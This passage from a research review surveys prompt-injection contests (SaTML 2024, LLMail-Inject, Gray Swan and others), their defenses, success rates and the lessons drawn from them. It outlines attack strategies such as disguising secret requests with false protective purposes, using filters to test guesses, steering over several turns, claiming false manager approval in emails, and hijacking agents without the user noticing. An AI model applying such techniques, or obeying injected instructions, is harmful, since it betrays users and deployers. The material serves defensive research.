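The organizers hoped that others would use the chats to fine-tune more resistant models, build detectors that examine a model's internal activity, and develop defenses that work over several messages. But studies that train or test anything on the chats are hard to find. The Hugging Face page for the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues lists no models or applications that link to the paper. This is weak evidence, since the page counts only projects whose documentation contains the link.

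Two surveys, for example, cite the contest without using the released chats. Both titles begin with "SoK," short for "systematization of knowledge." *SoK* (2026), which presents a classification of prompt injections called PIAtlas, breaks the winning teams' strategies into components. For example, it splits Hestia's offer to help protect the secret into a false protective purpose and a request to write something that contains the secret. It leaves the use of filters to check guesses out of the classification because it considers this a way to search for an attack, not to write one. The analysis relies entirely on the competition paper's descriptions and two sample chats.

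In the other survey, *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules) from 48 sources. The collection does not include the SaTML chats, which would have fit poorly because each entry stores one system prompt and one user prompt, and most entries concern requests for harmful content.

Developers of injection detectors have generally gone elsewhere for their data:

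- *CourtGuard* (2025) tests a detector on 5,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a later email contest, and on two other datasets.
- *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, takes its largest outside share of attacks, 8,423 examples, from a dataset called SPML.
- *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tests a detector on 2,400 conversations from three other collections. The detector did worse on these than on single messages.

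A detector must learn to let ordinary messages through, but the contest data consists almost entirely of attacks. Even the chats labeled unsuccessful are failed attacks, so a developer would need harmless examples from another source. PIDS-Bench, by comparison, includes more than 16,000 such examples.

Some researchers may not know about the release. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), on detecting attacks spread over several messages, states that "no public multi-turn prompt injection dataset exists." The SaTML release, by then public for well over a year, contains about 25,000 chats with two or more attacker messages. To fill this apparent gap, the study built 579 artificial conversations out of sentences from single-message attacks, and 100 of them open with harmless messages before the attack. Hestia and Shrug Face had opened attacks on real defenses the same way, and their chats are in the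 SaTML release.

Researchers can replay the one-message attacks against a newer model unchanged, but longer chats are harder to replay. In those, the attacker wrote each later message in response to an answer from GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. A different model would answer differently, so the later messages may no longer make sense. A failed replay would therefore be weak evidence that the same attacker would have failed when responding to the new model.

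## The organizers' lessons and how later contests bear on them (2024 to 2026)

Debenedetti and colleagues end their paper with five lessons for people who build or test chatbots. The lessons are based on one contest, which used two models that are now old and a task few real attackers face. Since then, researchers have run several larger contests with other tasks, newer models and professionally built defenses. The results support some of the lessons better than others.

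### Adaptive attacks

The best-supported lesson is that testers should judge a defense by attacks designed for it. Many entrants correctly guessed that other teams' defenses would resemble their own, so they could prepare attacks on defenses they had never seen, including some that seemed robust against simple tricks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same case for the whole field in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Florian Tramèr, an organizer of the SaTML contest, is one of the main authors. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 recent defenses they tested, although most of the papers introducing those defenses had reported success rates near zero. They argue that blocking a fixed list of old attacks shows very little, because real attackers will try something else. They add that a test can never prove a defense secure, and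 that a failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the testers tried hard to break the defense.

Human attackers did better than automated ones in that study, which is a good argument for public contests. But the SaTML teams had small budgets for model queries, and Nasr and colleagues want testers not to artificially limit the attacker's computing budget. With more money, other teams might have broken the defense that only WreckTheLine got past.

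### LLMail-Inject

The main successor was LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with academic partners between December 2024 and April 2025. Its first phase was an official competition of the next SaTML conference. Sahar Abdelnabi and Javier Rando helped organize both contests. Ahmed Salem, Giovanni Cherubin and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin of Microsoft, who had submitted prize-winning entries in 2024, joined them as organizers of LLMail-Inject. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* lists the organizers.

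The contest tested indirect prompt injection. Rather than talking to the model as before, each attacker wrote an email to an imaginary user, whose assistant could read the inbox and send messages. The user then made an ordinary request, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specific message that the user had not asked for.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels. On the first, the assistant summarized two emails, and on the second, ten. On the third, the assistant searched the inbox by topic, so the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant. On the fourth, the attacker also had to steal data by getting the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and put it in the outgoing message.

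The organizers chose the defenses:

- Spotlighting marks the emails as outside data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a text classifier that looks for signs of injection.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
- The LLM judge is a language model with instructions to flag injections.

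A fifth option combined all four defenses. Five options across four levels and two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, made 40 targets. The organizers told attackers which defense they faced and how it worked, whereas attackers in 2024 had to find this out for themselves. The contest did not penalize failed attempts.

The first phase had 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. The organizers then strengthened the defenses, partly by blocking earlier attacks and paraphrases of them, and ran a second phase with 218 new participants and 90,916 submissions. The 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all of these prompts, the contest platform, and every defense except Microsoft's classifier, for which they published the classification of each submission.

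### How well the detectors worked

Fewer than 1 percent of first-phase submissions passed every step. About 4 percent of the undetected emails made the assistant call its sending tool, compared with 19 percent of the detected ones. Some of this gap comes from harmless emails that participants sent to probe the defenses. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also see a trade-off between wording an email to escape detection and getting the assistant to act.

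After the contest, they ran the detectors on every email that had triggered the tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The table combines the detectors' catch rates on these emails with three other measurements.

| Defense | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | Teams that succeeded at data theft | Average attempts before first success | False alarms on real emails |
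|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 | 4–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| Combined | 99.8% | Not given | 17% | Not given | 10% |

(The ranges cover different versions of a detector. The team figures are for first-phase teams that tried the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini.)

The judge caught 99.4 percent of attacks, but this is weak evidence against the 2024 finding that attackers get past every defense. Most of the emails in that test came from people attacking a different defense, which makes it close to the fixed test that Nasr and colleagues warn against. When teams targeted the judge itself, about a third of those that tried the data-theft level got through. Stacking the defenses roughly halved that share.

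In the second phase, nobody got past the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini, a result with no counterpart in 2024. The organizers changed so many things at once that they can't say which change helped most. The combined detectors also wrongly flagged one in ten of 1,000 emails from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this too many for real use without further tuning.

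Still, the second phase of LLMail-Inject qualifies one of the 2024 organizers' arguments. They wrote that an attacker can keep trying until a filter fails, while the defender can't update the filter constantly. Their rules froze every defense before the attacks began. The defenders in LLMail-Inject got one update, and it made a large difference, even though the attacks also became harder for the text classifier to catch.

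### Leaked secrets and injected instructions

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attackers are likely to evade output filters. The defenders in their contest knew exactly what to protect, a string of only six characters, and attackers still reconstructed it from text that the filters allowed. The organizers expect filtering to be harder for vague categories such as misinformation, or for large bodies of information such as other customers' data. Stricter filters also make a model less useful.

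The LLM judge's good results don't refute this, because detecting an injected instruction is a different problem from filtering output for a secret. An output filter checks a reply after the model has already used the secret. The defender knows the secret but can't list in advance every form it could take in the reply, and any reply from which an attacker can work it out is a leak.

A detector that reads incoming email has no known string to search for. But the attacker can disguise the text only so far, because it must still make the model act. In LLMail-Inject, the attacker also had to get the assistant to produce a tool call with the right recipient and content, while a SaTML attacker could use an answer in almost any form.

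Prompt injections are hard to detect in email because ordinary emails also contain instructions. Whether a request to send a report is an attack depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and what the user wants done. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. Two text classifiers distinguished the versions about as well as chance. The classifiers saw only the email, which can't show whether the user had given permission, so better training on email text alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

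Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always claim whatever fact would make the request proper, such as a manager's approval. If the assistant cannot check, it must either accept false claims or reject true ones. The argument depends on that condition, and an assistant that could confirm the approval with the manager would avoid much of the problem. In the SaTML competition, revealing the secret was always wrong, so this ambiguity did not arise.

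### Filters as a source of information, and decoys

Another lesson is that a filter can help the attacker. In 2024, successful teams used the replies to work out how filters operated, and sometimes used the filters to check a guess. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a filter's effect on the whole system.

LLMail-Inject can't show how much such leaks help, because its organizers told every attacker whether the defense had detected the email. A real attacker would often get less feedback than that. But participants never saw the assistant's reply, and the winner pointed out to MSRC that a real attacker would test on their own account first. To measure the effect, a contest would have to give feedback to only some of the attackers facing the same defense.

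The lesson about decoys is the most tentative. All three winning defense teams used them, and Debenedetti and colleagues write that such workarounds are "(probably) more successful" than protecting the secret directly. But attackers learned to get around fixed decoys, and nobody compared the same defense with and without them.

The organizers' broader idea was to make attacks systematically require more computation. Breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has, and Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. Decoys fall far short of that standard, since they only make an attacker ask some extra questions. Requiring extra work can still be useful against less determined attackers. In LLMail-Inject, successful teams needed nearly six times as many attempts against the judge as against the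 text classifier, and the additional attempts also give a defender more chances to notice an attack.

### Other contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Its targets were AI agents, models that can use tools such as a shopping site or a medical database. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Rando, by then at Anthropic, is one of the paper's authors.

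*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lakera used a new version of Gandalf to collect attacks on ten simulated applications. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025.

| Contest | Task | Who supplied the defenses | Scale | Attack data | Main result |
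|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | Make an email assistant send an unauthorized message | Organizers | 839 people, 208,095 distinct prompts | Public | Stacked defenses greatly reduced success |
| Zou and colleagues | Make agents break their rules, by chat or through outside data | Model developers, plus rules from the organizers | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | Private | All 22 models failed on every type of target behavior |
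| Bazinska and colleagues | Attack one step of an application's work | Organizers, with prompts and a model as judge | 947 people, 194,331 distinct attacks | Only the weaker attacks | Reasoning usually improved security, but size had no clear effect |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | Extract data or manipulate a chatbot's output | Organizers | 217 active players | Aggregate figures | 98% solved the first challenge and 34% the last |
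| Dziemian and colleagues | Hijack agents through outside data without the user noticing | Model developers | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts | 95 attacks | Success ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model |

None of these contests had rival teams write the defenses, so the SaTML contest is still the better source on what motivated defenders come up with. But it covered only direct attacks. In the contest that Zou and colleagues describe, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 percent. For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to the SaTML task, the figures were 7.8 and 29.8 percent. The two kinds of attack were tested in different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

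The HackerOne and Hack The Box results suggest that layered defenses slow attackers, as in LLMail-Inject. Players also solved data-extraction challenges less often (75 percent) than output-manipulation challenges (83 percent). That comparison is weak because there were only two manipulation challenges, and Bozdemir and colleagues counted only people who had solved at least one challenge as active.

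Researchers disagree about whether letting a model reason before it answers makes it safer. Zou and colleagues found little or no benefit in the models they compared. Bazinska and colleagues replayed 210 strong attacks on 34 models and found that reasoning clearly improved security in most of the models but worsened it in two of the smallest. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they ran the same attacks on many models with reasoning both on and off.

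### Conversations and repeated attempts

Debenedetti and colleagues consider single-message tests inadequate because an attacker can steer a model gradually over a conversation, with messages that each look harmless. The winning attackers did this, but the contest's figures on chat length can't show how much it helped. Most later contests gave each attack only one message. A single message was realistic for LLMail-Inject, where the attacker sends an email and doesn't talk to the assistant.

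Bazinska and colleagues defend single-step tests by arguing that a model that is weak in one step will also be weak over several. Such tests are therefore good for finding weak models, but a model that passes may still fail in a longer conversation. The organizers' objection therefore still applies to chatbots.

Tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, give better evidence on repeated attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of how well a system resists repeated attacks.

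### Security through system design

Some of the 2024 organizers have since worked on defenses that don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. Debenedetti and Tramèr co-wrote *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

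Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. In one of the designs, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and emailing them to the boss's address before it opens the calendar. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry then can't add a recipient or another action, but they can still change what the email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that agents built this way can do fewer things. They consider filters useful for making attacks harder, but not a guarantee of security.

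The SaTML organizers had banned the equivalent solution, in which a second model would write the answer without seeing the secret. The defenders' poor results therefore apply to prompts and filters, and provide little evidence about systems that keep the secret from the model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation also blocks useful information. If an email truthfully reports that a manager has approved a refund, an assistant that may not act on emails will ignore the approval. *SecureGARD* (2026) controls an agent's use of tools through explicit rules outside the model. With five models, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a fixed set of tests that Debenedetti, Tramèr and others published in 2024, though an adaptive attacker would be a harder test. But the agents completed only 23 to 70 percent of their legitimate tasks, depending on the model and on whether they were under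 attack.

### Newer models

After LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that the contest had not used. In the latest version of their paper, they report success rates of 58 percent on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini, 23 percent on GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 32 percent on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. On earlier benchmarks, attack success rates had stayed below 5 percent for SecAlign and had reached at most 0.2 percent for GPT-5 in tests of agents, so a low rate on one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

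They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the contest data. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't refine the attacks after seeing the results, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

Models have continued to get better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. A month later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI had therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks, which it uses to make later models more resistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99 percent against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection.
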